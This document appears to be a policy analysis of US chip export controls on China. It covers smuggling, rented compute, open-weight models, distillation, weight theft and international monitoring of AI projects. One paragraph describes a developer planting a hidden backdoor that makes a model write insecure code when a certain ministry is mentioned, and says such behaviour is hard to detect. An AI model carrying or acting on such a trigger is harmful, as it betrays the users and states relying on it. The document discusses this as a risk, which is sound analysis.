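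No reliable public total exists for this channel. The Nusajaya site alone has almost as much compute as all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but nobody has published how much of it Chinese companies use. A $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, which Moonshot recently gave up, gives some idea of the scale, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. At $2.60 per H100-hour, $150 million would rent about 6,600 H100-equivalents for a year, enough for a training run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

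Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on renting capacity in foreign data centres, while other Chinese developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000, which is three times the 2024 estimate and not far below Huawei's output that year.

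Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. CNAS (2025) put the 2024 figure at around 140,000 chips, or about a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The ranges overlap heavily because all the estimates rely on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. Court cases and news reports describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of missing or diverted chips, and Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists find between 10 and 80 per cent of the total. Trade records also suggest a large flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

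How much diverted chips help a frontier developer depends on who gets them. One Chinese vendor described orders of 200 to 300 chips, which are useful for experiments but far too few for a frontier training run. But two alleged schemes account for nearly 90 per cent of the diverted compute in the cases Epoch AI lists, and a scheme of that size could supply a large cluster. The trend since 2025 is uncertain. US authorities have disrupted several major operations, which could reduce the flow considerably if most of the volume passes through a few big schemes.

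### Chipmaking in China

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. According to IDC, it has 28 per cent of the Chinese market by number of chips, close behind Nvidia's 34 per cent. Alibaba's chip unit has 7 per cent, and Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon have 3 to 5 per cent each.

Huawei looks much weaker when its output is compared with Nvidia's worldwide output by computing performance. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for all of 2026 and an assumed price for Huawei's chip.

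| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their total compute, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chip compared below | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 13.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei's new Ascend chip is about half as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, can fit about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC can with the process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its next system will link up to 8,192, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, although distant chips exchange data more slowly than neighbouring ones. The Ascend and Nvidia's B300 offer about the same memory bandwidth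 per dollar, which matters a great deal for inference.

Software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. More recently, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* found that Chinese chips were running popular models and beginning to train some. Triolo expects it to be clear in 2027 whether these chips can sustain long training runs.

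### How the US controls grew

The United States put controls on chipmaking equipment for China as early as 2019. Broad rules in October 2022 added advanced AI chips, supercomputers and more equipment. The rules restricted chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia could comply by slowing those links. It did this with the H800, which DeepSeek used for V3.

In October 2023, BIS closed that gap by replacing the test with one based on performance per unit of chip area. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains, it also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries, and restricted more chipmaking equipment.

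BIS next targeted China's own production, restricting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and further equipment in December 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing an independent Chinese chip industry. A month later, new checks for chip factories and packaging companies made it harder for a restricted customer to order chips under another name. Such orders were a real problem, since a teardown of Huawei's main 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC.

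January 2025 also brought the AI Diffusion Rule, the only attempt to ration chips for most of the world. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. The United States and 18 allies could have unlimited chips, China and other arms-embargoed countries could expect refusal, and every other country had a default quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At the H100's 8-bit speed:

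TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

790 million ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s

Nusajaya now has more than eleven times that amount at a single site. Countries could qualify for more, but the AI Diffusion Rule would have held back the spread of large data centres to places like Malaysia. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

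Policy on China then loosened for a while. From January 2026, BIS considered applications to sell chips like the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, including a cap at half the computing performance shipped to US customers. In May, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences wherever they were, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

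The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented compute. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP of controlled chips, or about 750 H100s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, and that the rule covers access through intermediaries and can apply to chips already installed. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that it also covers training a model for a Chinese company. Some operators that already provide such access have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

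At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. A Chinese company that stays just under the limit could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 in about five months, but it would need four years to train a model like Llama 3.1 405B. The limit therefore allows experiments and the training of models well behind the frontier. A company might also rent small clusters at several unlinked sites, which would help it serve customers but not complete one large training run.

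The November rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some US companies. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Malaysia faces new limits on its imports because of what foreign companies might do with the chips.

The legal basis for restricting remote access to chips is open to challenge. BIS holds that its 2023 rule already prohibited renting chips to Chinese companies. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had said computing services fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access.

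Congress may soon tighten export controls by law. By 4 December 2026, its leaders had approved adding three bills to the annual defence bill, which still has to pass. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or monitor inventories. The Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, would have US officials first negotiate with allies and then impose American controls on foreign toolmakers such as ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Lawmakers softened one part of the Match Act so that toolmakers would need permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so.

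### Have the controls raised China's barrier?

Chinese developers complain about the shortage of chips. Egan notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's problem is chip bans, not money. In 2025 the shortage was most visible in inference. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slow responses, usage limits and dropped connections, and reports that DeepSeek delayed a model to avoid such problems.

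The delays of late 2026 are harder to interpret. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. The remote-access rule came too late to be the main cause. One Reuters source attributed the delay partly to US companies' better safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could postpone the release to early 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of Brookings says that less distillation slows the later stages of training, which produce updates to existing models, while less compute slows the large pretraining runs needed for a new flagship model.

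Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign compute. With yearly releases, its newest model would be six months old on average, up from three. Other things equal, Moonshot would fall three months further behind the frontier, which leading Chinese models already trail by four to eight months. The release estimate comes from an anonymous source and describes the worst case for a company that depends unusually heavily on rented chips. Moonshot is already looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

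The strongest evidence against a large effect from export controls is that the Chinese lag did not clearly grow in 2025 and 2026, after three years of controls. Chinese developers also became very good at saving compute, which the chip shortage gave them a reason to do. But their efficiency does not show that the controls failed, since the same developers might have done better with more chips. They also used smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models to make up for what they could not buy. US authorities and companies are now trying to restrict all three, so the next year should be a better test of the controls than the last three.

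Export controls have probably done much more to keep China from matching the most advanced models than to keep it from reaching a fixed level of capability. In theory, the chips Huawei made in 2025 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under a week at 40 per cent utilisation. Poor software makes a single run on all those chips unrealistic, but their total computing power is large enough that a determined government could train a good model on Chinese chips alone. It could not run as many experiments or serve as many users as American companies, whose chips support thousands of experiments and hundreds of millions of users.

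### Why chip controls work sooner and equipment controls last longer

A ban on chips works within months because it directly limits how much computing power buyers can add, but its effect weakens as they find other sources. A ban on manufacturing equipment barely affects chip supply in the first year, since factories can keep using their existing machines and stocks of parts. It matters more later, when the factories need to expand or make better chips.

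Stockpiling has delayed the effect of export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the ban of December 2024, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei is likely to make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, of which about 510,000 would contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, 240,000 would contain Chinese HBM, and 750,000 would use slower memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

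Controls on lithography work even more slowly. SMIC has no EUV machines, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have a substitute before 2030. SMIC can still produce fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. Until SMIC has better machines, TSMC should be able to fit about twice as many transistors into the same area, regardless of Chinese demand for Ascend chips.

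The two kinds of control also affect each other. A ban on foreign chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). It can spend the money on better designs, and its new customers find faults in its software. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI companies kept running into its limits, and Chinese developers could now help Huawei in the same way. Equipment controls limit how many chips Huawei can make with the extra money, but they do not stop its engineers from learning.

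A second supplier could emerge in this way around the end of the decade. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. With Chinese HBM alone, it would make the equivalent of only about 1 million in 2028, so output would have to grow more than tenfold in two years, which seems doubtful. Even that 2030 output would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

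Twelve million H100-equivalents is more than half of all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025. If China produced that much each year, it could sell some of it abroad. A state that the United States had refused to supply could then buy enough Chinese chips to train models as capable as those of 2025 or 2026, though not enough to compete at the frontier. The United States could keep its lead over China and still lose much of its control over which other states get chips.

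### The argument over denial

Critics of chip export controls cite communications satellites as a warning. In 1998, Congress placed satellites under the same export rules as missiles after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. A former congressman who voted for the change argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. He expects chip buyers to turn away from American products too if the new bills pass. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the controls forced the company to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei.

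Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace Nvidia. Chris McGuire argues this in *China's AI Chip Deficit* for the Council on Foreign Relations, and Epoch AI's production estimates support it for the next few years. The comparison with satellites is also weaker than it looks, because foreign satellite makers could find substitutes for American parts, while a Chinese chipmaker has no other source of EUV machines. The critics' case would become much stronger if China developed its own EUV machines.

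The two sides also disagree about what Beijing would do if the controls ended. China would probably build its own chip industry with or without them, although critics argue that the controls created its drive for independence. Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018, four years before the broad controls on chips. The Chinese government restricted H20 imports after Washington allowed them again, and it requires companies to get approval even for the Nvidia chips they can legally buy. The controls have, however, made private companies much more willing to help build a domestic industry. Chinese developers still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

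The Townhall column argues that export controls could reduce American research budgets, because sales abroad pay for the next generation of chips. This objection is weak while TSMC's most advanced production lines are fully booked, since Nvidia can probably sell most of what it makes to other buyers. It would be stronger if demand for AI chips fell.

The White House has had a different reason to oppose new laws. In January 2026, David Sacks, then its adviser on AI, endorsed a claim that the AI Overwatch bill would limit the president's freedom to manage chip exports. Brian Mast, the Republican who sponsored the House version, replied that AI chips matter to future wars and deserve oversight like that of arms sales. Presidents do use export controls in negotiations. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) reports that BIS suspended a new rule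 on the affiliates of restricted companies in November 2025, after China paused its own limits on rare earth exports. A fixed ban would make the policy more predictable, but it would remove a concession the United States can offer when China threatens to withhold materials that American industry needs.

Egan falls between the two camps. She wants stricter enforcement against China but warns that relying too much on restrictions alienates allies and encourages alternative supply chains. She would offer partner countries American compute on good terms, so that they have little reason to look elsewhere. The November rule makes this harder in Southeast Asia, where governments had welcomed American chips and now face licence requirements. They cannot easily turn to Huawei for now, because China does not make enough AI chips even for its own developers.

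## How states obtain capable models without training them from scratch

A state that can't get enough chips to train a strong model may still be able to use one that someone else has trained. It can download an open-weight model and adapt it, train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, or steal a model's trained parameters (its weights). Each avoids most of the cost of training. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

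### Downloading an open-weight model

In the last three months of 2026, a Chinese, a French and an American company each released the weights of a very large model.

| Model | Developer | Weights released | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Size at 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.4 terabytes |
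| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | October | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 0.5 terabytes |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 0.55 terabytes |

These models use only a small share of their parameters for any one token, which reduces the computation needed. But the next token may need different parameters, so the chips have to hold all of them in memory, and this sets the minimum number of chips. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, the 4-bit version of Ergo needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the full-precision version needs 16. Four GB300s would cost about $160,000 at the price of the closely related B300.

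Mistral trained its model, which is about the same size as Ergo, on 4,000 Nvidia chips for roughly two months (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). A state can run a model of this size on about a thousandth as many chips as Mistral used for training.

K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based, runs more efficiently on more than the minimum number of chips, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends linking at least 64. That many B300s would cost about $2.6 million, which almost any government could afford. The chips need not come from Nvidia. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Moonshot also tested K3 on other companies' processors.

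How close an open model brings a state to the frontier depends on the task. Amazon (2026) compared open and closed models when it released Ergo. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On a private Amazon test of very long tasks, Ergo scored highest among the open models with 20.5, but Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. The private test is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work because developers can't tune their models to it. The gap is also hard to attribute to bias, since Amazon had an incentive to choose tests that suited Ergo. Open models trail the frontier by several months on average, but they seem to be much further behind on long, independent work.

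### Adapting the download

A downloaded model may know little about a country's laws or handle its language badly. The state can correct this by training the model a little further on its own examples, and the compute this takes can be tiny. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier Moonshot model, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. Suppose a state adapts that model with 4 billion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token:

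pretraining: 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

adaptation: 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Adapting the model takes about 0.03 per cent of the compute used to pretrain it. At 40 per cent utilisation and $2.60 per H100-hour, this costs about $1,400, compared with $5.4 million for pretraining. The model is too large to train on one chip, but 256 H100s could adapt it in about two hours. Preparing good examples and repeating failed attempts would probably cost more than the final run.

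Making a model more capable in general takes far more compute than adapting it to particular needs. Moonshot produced K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more compute in the later stages of training, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning between the preview of Large 4 and its full release, and the model's score on a test of coding agents rose from 28 to 41 per cent. If Mistral used all 4,000 chips for those three weeks, the improvement took about a third as much chip time as the original training. A state with a few hundred chips can adapt an open model to its needs but can't expect to improve the model as the developer would.

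### Distilling a stronger model

Distillation is useful when the best model is closed, or when the state wants a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The stronger model, known as the teacher, answers many questions or works through tasks. The state's developers select good answers and train a smaller model, the student, to produce similar ones. They need access to the teacher, a student that already has basic abilities (often an open-weight model), and enough chips to train the student.

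Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million output tokens, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so generating 4 billion tokens with it would cost about $40,000.

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on how broad the student's abilities have to be. Epoch AI compares R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, with students of several sizes. On a mathematics test, R1 scored 97.3 per cent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9. On hard science questions, the scores were 71.5, 62.1 and 33.8, and guessing would give about 25. Small students can evidently learn a way of solving problems from a teacher, but they can't store all its knowledge. Distillation can cut pretraining compute by orders of magnitude for a narrow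 skill like mathematics, and perhaps severalfold for broad ability.

Distillation also gives the student model little practice in working out its own approach to a task. A developer that wants a strong agent still has to run reinforcement learning, which needs chips, practice tasks and people who know how to set them up.

Distillation is common worldwide and not in itself illegal. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that it had spread from universities into ordinary industry. The dispute is over developers that collect outputs covertly and on a huge scale. US officials told Chinese regulators in July that some of this could be theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but promised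 nothing specific.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much disputed distillation has contributed to any particular model. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation efforts by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, but Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in the model's design, according to VOA. Both statements could be true. More importantly for a state that relies on distillation, the owner of the teacher model can restrict access, hide the model's reasoning or keep its best model for selected customers.

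### Stealing the weights

Theft is the only one of these methods that can give a state a complete closed frontier model. The state needs a copy of the weights and enough chips to run them. It does not have to pay for the training run or the research behind it, and the stolen model is as capable as the original.

Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, so a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars can fit on a single hard drive. He adds that developers make many copies during ordinary training, spread across different chips. An outsider may break into the company's systems to steal a copy, but an insider would find it much easier to take one. The owner still has its own model, so it may not notice the theft. Even if it does, the thief can make more copies, and nobody has yet found a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

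If open models stay four to eight months behind the frontier, a state that steals the best model today could download an equally good one for free within that time. Theft would therefore be most valuable when the state has an urgent use for the model, such as finding software flaws before others do, or when no developer is willing to release a model with the same abilities. The state would also have to write or adapt software to run the model efficiently, without the developer's help, and use the model without revealing the theft.

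### The same model on 100 chips and on 100,000

A state can have a strong model and still lack the computing capacity to use it widely. Within 48 hours, demand for K3 came close to the limit of the computing capacity of Moonshot, the company that developed it, and Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out*. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, links the pause to China's wider shortage of AI chips.

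Suppose two states download Ergo, and one has 100 GB300 chips while the other has 100,000. Each copy runs on four chips. Ergo took 14.3 minutes on average to do Amazon's software engineering tasks, so a copy working on one task at a time would finish about 100 a day. A copy can serve several users at once, and ten seems a reasonable assumption.

| | 100 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the chips | $4 million | $4 billion |
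| Copies of the model | 25 | 25,000 |
| Tasks in progress at once | 250 | 250,000 |
| Tasks attempted per day | 25,000 | 25 million |

The smaller state benefits from having its copies of the model do 25 tasks a day for each of 1,000 officials, but the larger state can do the same for a million people. If each copy could handle more or fewer tasks at once, both states' totals would change, but the larger state's would still be 1,000 times the smaller state's.

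The larger state can also use its chips to get better answers. Ergo solved 65 per cent of Amazon's tasks, and models often do better when they can reason longer or try again. If the smaller state uses ten times as much computation per task, it can attempt only 2,500 tasks a day instead of 25,000. The larger state could attempt all 25,000 with a thousand times the original amount of computation for each.

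Take a very hard problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a single attempt succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time, a thousand independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The real gain would usually be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. The state must also be able to recognise the right answer, which is fairly easy for a software flaw that engineers can test and much harder for a proposed military strategy. Where answers are easy to check, two states with identical models effectively have different capabilities if one can run many more attempts than the other.

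### What a state with a copy still lacks

A state with a copy of a model's weights still depends on someone else for the next model, and companies change their minds about releasing weights. In April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that the Chinese company Alibaba was moving towards closed models, but by July Alibaba was promising to release the weights of Qwen 3.8.

Governments may also restrict open releases. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed 40 additions to its list of controlled technology exports, most of them aimed at parts of the AI industry. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must already register such exports while officials consider the draft. It is still unclear what counts as exporting a model. Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights less than three weeks after the proposal, so the draft has not stopped open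 releases, but Beijing may be preparing the means to stop them. If China did ban them, other states could still use American and French open models, which are somewhat weaker.

The state also doesn't know exactly how the developer made the model. Moonshot released K3's weights, code and some of its training software, but it only described how it collected the data. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that nobody could reproduce the model from scratch with this material.

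Hidden behaviour is harder to deal with, because the state may never find out whether its model has any. A developer could, for example, train a model to write slightly insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain ministry. The state has all the model's parameters, but researchers can't yet reliably find such behaviour by examining trillions of them, and testers can't try every possible request. Cutting the model off from the internet prevents it from sending data out, but its code could still be insecure. Having several suppliers helps, because a weakness planted by one developer is unlikely to be in another's model. A state can therefore use a French or American model to check a Chinese model's work.

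A developer can also leave abilities out of a model. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on one test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot announced this, but another developer might release a weakened model without telling anyone.

### Whether the barrier has ended or moved

Barnett's paper supports the view that open weights could make the compute barrier ineffective. Limiting training chips matters because it limits who has the resulting model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with a handful of chips can use them, and no government can recall them. The barrier then only delays access to a frontier capability until an open model matches it. Barnett argues that if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, governments would have to control even small clusters, which he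 considers far harder than controlling training.

The opposing view is that open weights move the barrier from training to use. The Decoder cites Moonshot's shortage as evidence that open models do not reduce the need for computing power. Most of what a government wants from AI, such as running public services, analysing intelligence or speeding up research, depends on how much work the model can do. In the example above, the smaller state has a free copy of Ergo but gets only a thousandth of the larger state's output. Barnett concedes that if a model becomes dangerous only after a very large amount of reasoning, that reasoning may be feasible only on large clusters.

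The second view is right about most economic and military uses, but it understates how much easier the new barrier is to overcome. Training needs a large number of chips from the start, because a state with a tenth of them would take ten times as long and the model may be out of date by then. A state can begin inference with very few. Four chips run one copy of Ergo, eight run two, and a government can add more as it finds uses for them or rent some where export rules allow it. More efficient models also let it do more with the same chips. Mistral Large 4 roughly matched the leading open model on a coding index with 47 per cent fewer tokens per task, which would allow almost twice as many tasks if each token took the same amount of compute.

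Inference compute is not a useful barrier, however, when a danger needs only one copy of a model and a few days of work. The state with 100 chips can run 25 copies, and so can any private group that can raise $4 million.

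## The argument that states able to build advanced AI are also able to monitor it

Almost any government can now run a downloaded model, but building a frontier model still costs billions of dollars. If only a few rich, well-organised states can build one, those states may also be able to monitor the most powerful AI, at home and in each other's countries.

### The premises, and what follows when the barrier falls

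The argument has four premises:

1. Building powerful AI takes chips, money, power and skill above some level.
2. Few states have that much.
3. The states that do also have satellites, intelligence services and administrations that can enforce rules at home.
4. Projects on that scale are large enough for outsiders to see.

If all four hold, the builders can watch one another, and each can police its own territory.

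By the same reasoning, a falling entry barrier is worrying because it lets states with weaker oversight build powerful AI. It also increases the number of pairs of states that have to trust each other, which grows much faster than the number of states, since n builders form n(n−1)/2 pairs.

Suppose each state has a score from 0 to 100 for its resources and the same score for its ability to monitor. Suppose also that each builder has a 5 per cent chance of secretly breaking an agreement in any year, independently of the others.

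| Score needed to build | States able to build | Monitoring score of the weakest builder | Pairs | Chance that at least one state cheats in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 | 90 | 1 | 10% |
| 60 | 9 | 60 | 36 | 37% |
| 30 | 20 | 30 | 190 | 64% |

The ability to build advanced AI and the ability to monitor it are perfectly correlated throughout, yet monitoring gets much harder as the barrier to building it falls. A correlation across states at one date shows only that the builders are better at monitoring than other states. They may still not be good enough, and later builders may be worse. Later builders might also be better if satellites and data analysis keep improving, since a state with a middling score in ten years might then monitor better than the best state does today.

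Monitoring among 20 states would probably take less work than the 190 pairs they form would suggest. Close allies may not need to inspect each other, and an international agency could inspect all 20 states without a separate arrangement for each pair, although every state would then have to trust the agency. The number of states still matters a great deal. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists it among the factors that decide whether an agreement is feasible, along with each state's ability to comply and to verify that others do.

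### Where the argument comes from

The parts of the argument are older than the huge data centres that make it plausible. Much of the early discussion concerned an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in capability as AI systems design their own successors. Several authors had called for regulation to slow it. Others had replied that competition between countries would defeat regulation, and some pointed to failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons.

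In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong concluded that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for the rare materials and large specialised equipment that a nuclear programme needs. AI research needed only skilled researchers and computing hardware, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every participating country. A state that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish. Shulman and Armstrong still thought states had stronger reasons to agree on AI than on nuclear weapons, because merely developing AI could endanger everyone. They suggested that early AI systems might help enforce the rules.

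*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Several writers cited in the paper thought a state could develop AGI in secret far more easily than nuclear weapons, and one expected most states to break a treaty for that reason. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that cutting-edge research tends to need major investments, which even fairly simple surveillance might detect. They also describe Shulman's idea of AI inspectors that could examine everything in a country but report only violations, to protect its other secrets.

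According to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an agency that only wants to follow the leading project can concentrate on the few projects with the most resources, while one that wants to prevent all unauthorised work must also watch many small projects and individuals. Carrigan (2023) reproduces the passage in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*. Bostrom thought that projects with a lot of physical equipment would be easier to monitor, but his example was the emulation of a whole human brain. AI research, he wrote, "requires only a personal computer".

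None of these discussions of monitoring claims that the states able to build AI are also the ones able to monitor it. Shulman's abstract doesn't mention such a link, and Shulman and Armstrong reject the premise that projects are easy to see. Bostrom and Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that premise conditionally, saying that a project is easier to detect if it needs a lot of equipment or money. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) suggests, citing Shulman's paper, that private developers will find it harder to stay hidden as government surveillance improves. Readers can infer from these claims that states' ability to build AI correlates with their ability to monitor it, but the sources support this conclusion less well than the individual premises, and none of these writers tests it against data on actual states.

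### What huge data centres changed

Bostrom's remark about personal computers no longer applies to frontier AI. Heim and colleagues argue that nobody can inconspicuously acquire or use the tens of thousands of chips needed for an advanced model. The United Nations briefing *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier developers can't do without it. Frontier AI now depends on the kind of rare, identifiable inputs that Shulman and Armstrong thought it lacked.

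Their description still fits much other AI work, such as adapting an open-weight model or developing many of the methods used in training. It may soon fit more training runs too. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, a run that needs 16,000 chips today will need fewer than 2,000 in two years. Shulman and Armstrong's pessimism is wrong about current frontier models, but it may therefore turn out to be right about models that only match an earlier frontier.

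### Whether builders and monitors are the same states

The United States and China fit the argument well because they have the most AI compute, large intelligence services and their own satellites. Other states fit it less well. A rich state can buy chips much faster than it can build an intelligence service, so it can become a major host of AI without becoming good at finding out what others are doing. The United Arab Emirates could be in this position if it completes its planned campus. The United States has pressed Malaysia to monitor its chips more closely, which suggests that Washington has doubts about oversight there too. Britain, by contrast, has long-established intelligence services but only a marginal share of AI supercomputing.

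Some monitoring has also become cheap. Epoch AI tracks large sites without a spy agency, and a small state could do the same or read Epoch's results. This weakens the correlation between being able to build advanced AI and being able to monitor it, because states that can't build frontier AI can now see large sites. But it helps monitoring, since more governments can check whether a large project exists.

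### Monitoring at home and monitoring a rival

A government can demand records, enter buildings, question staff and prosecute people who lie on its own territory, but in a rival's territory it depends on satellites, informants, intercepted communications and whatever the rival agrees to show.

The United States has shown that a government can act quickly at home once it knows which company to deal with. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled. The company then withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release.

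Finding unknown users is much harder. Dodge and Hochberg also cite a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, in which at least 11 organisations sought restricted American chips through cloud services. Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading American suppliers about where servers were going. These cases involve countries with capable administrations, so strong government at home doesn't guarantee that officials know who is using the chips.

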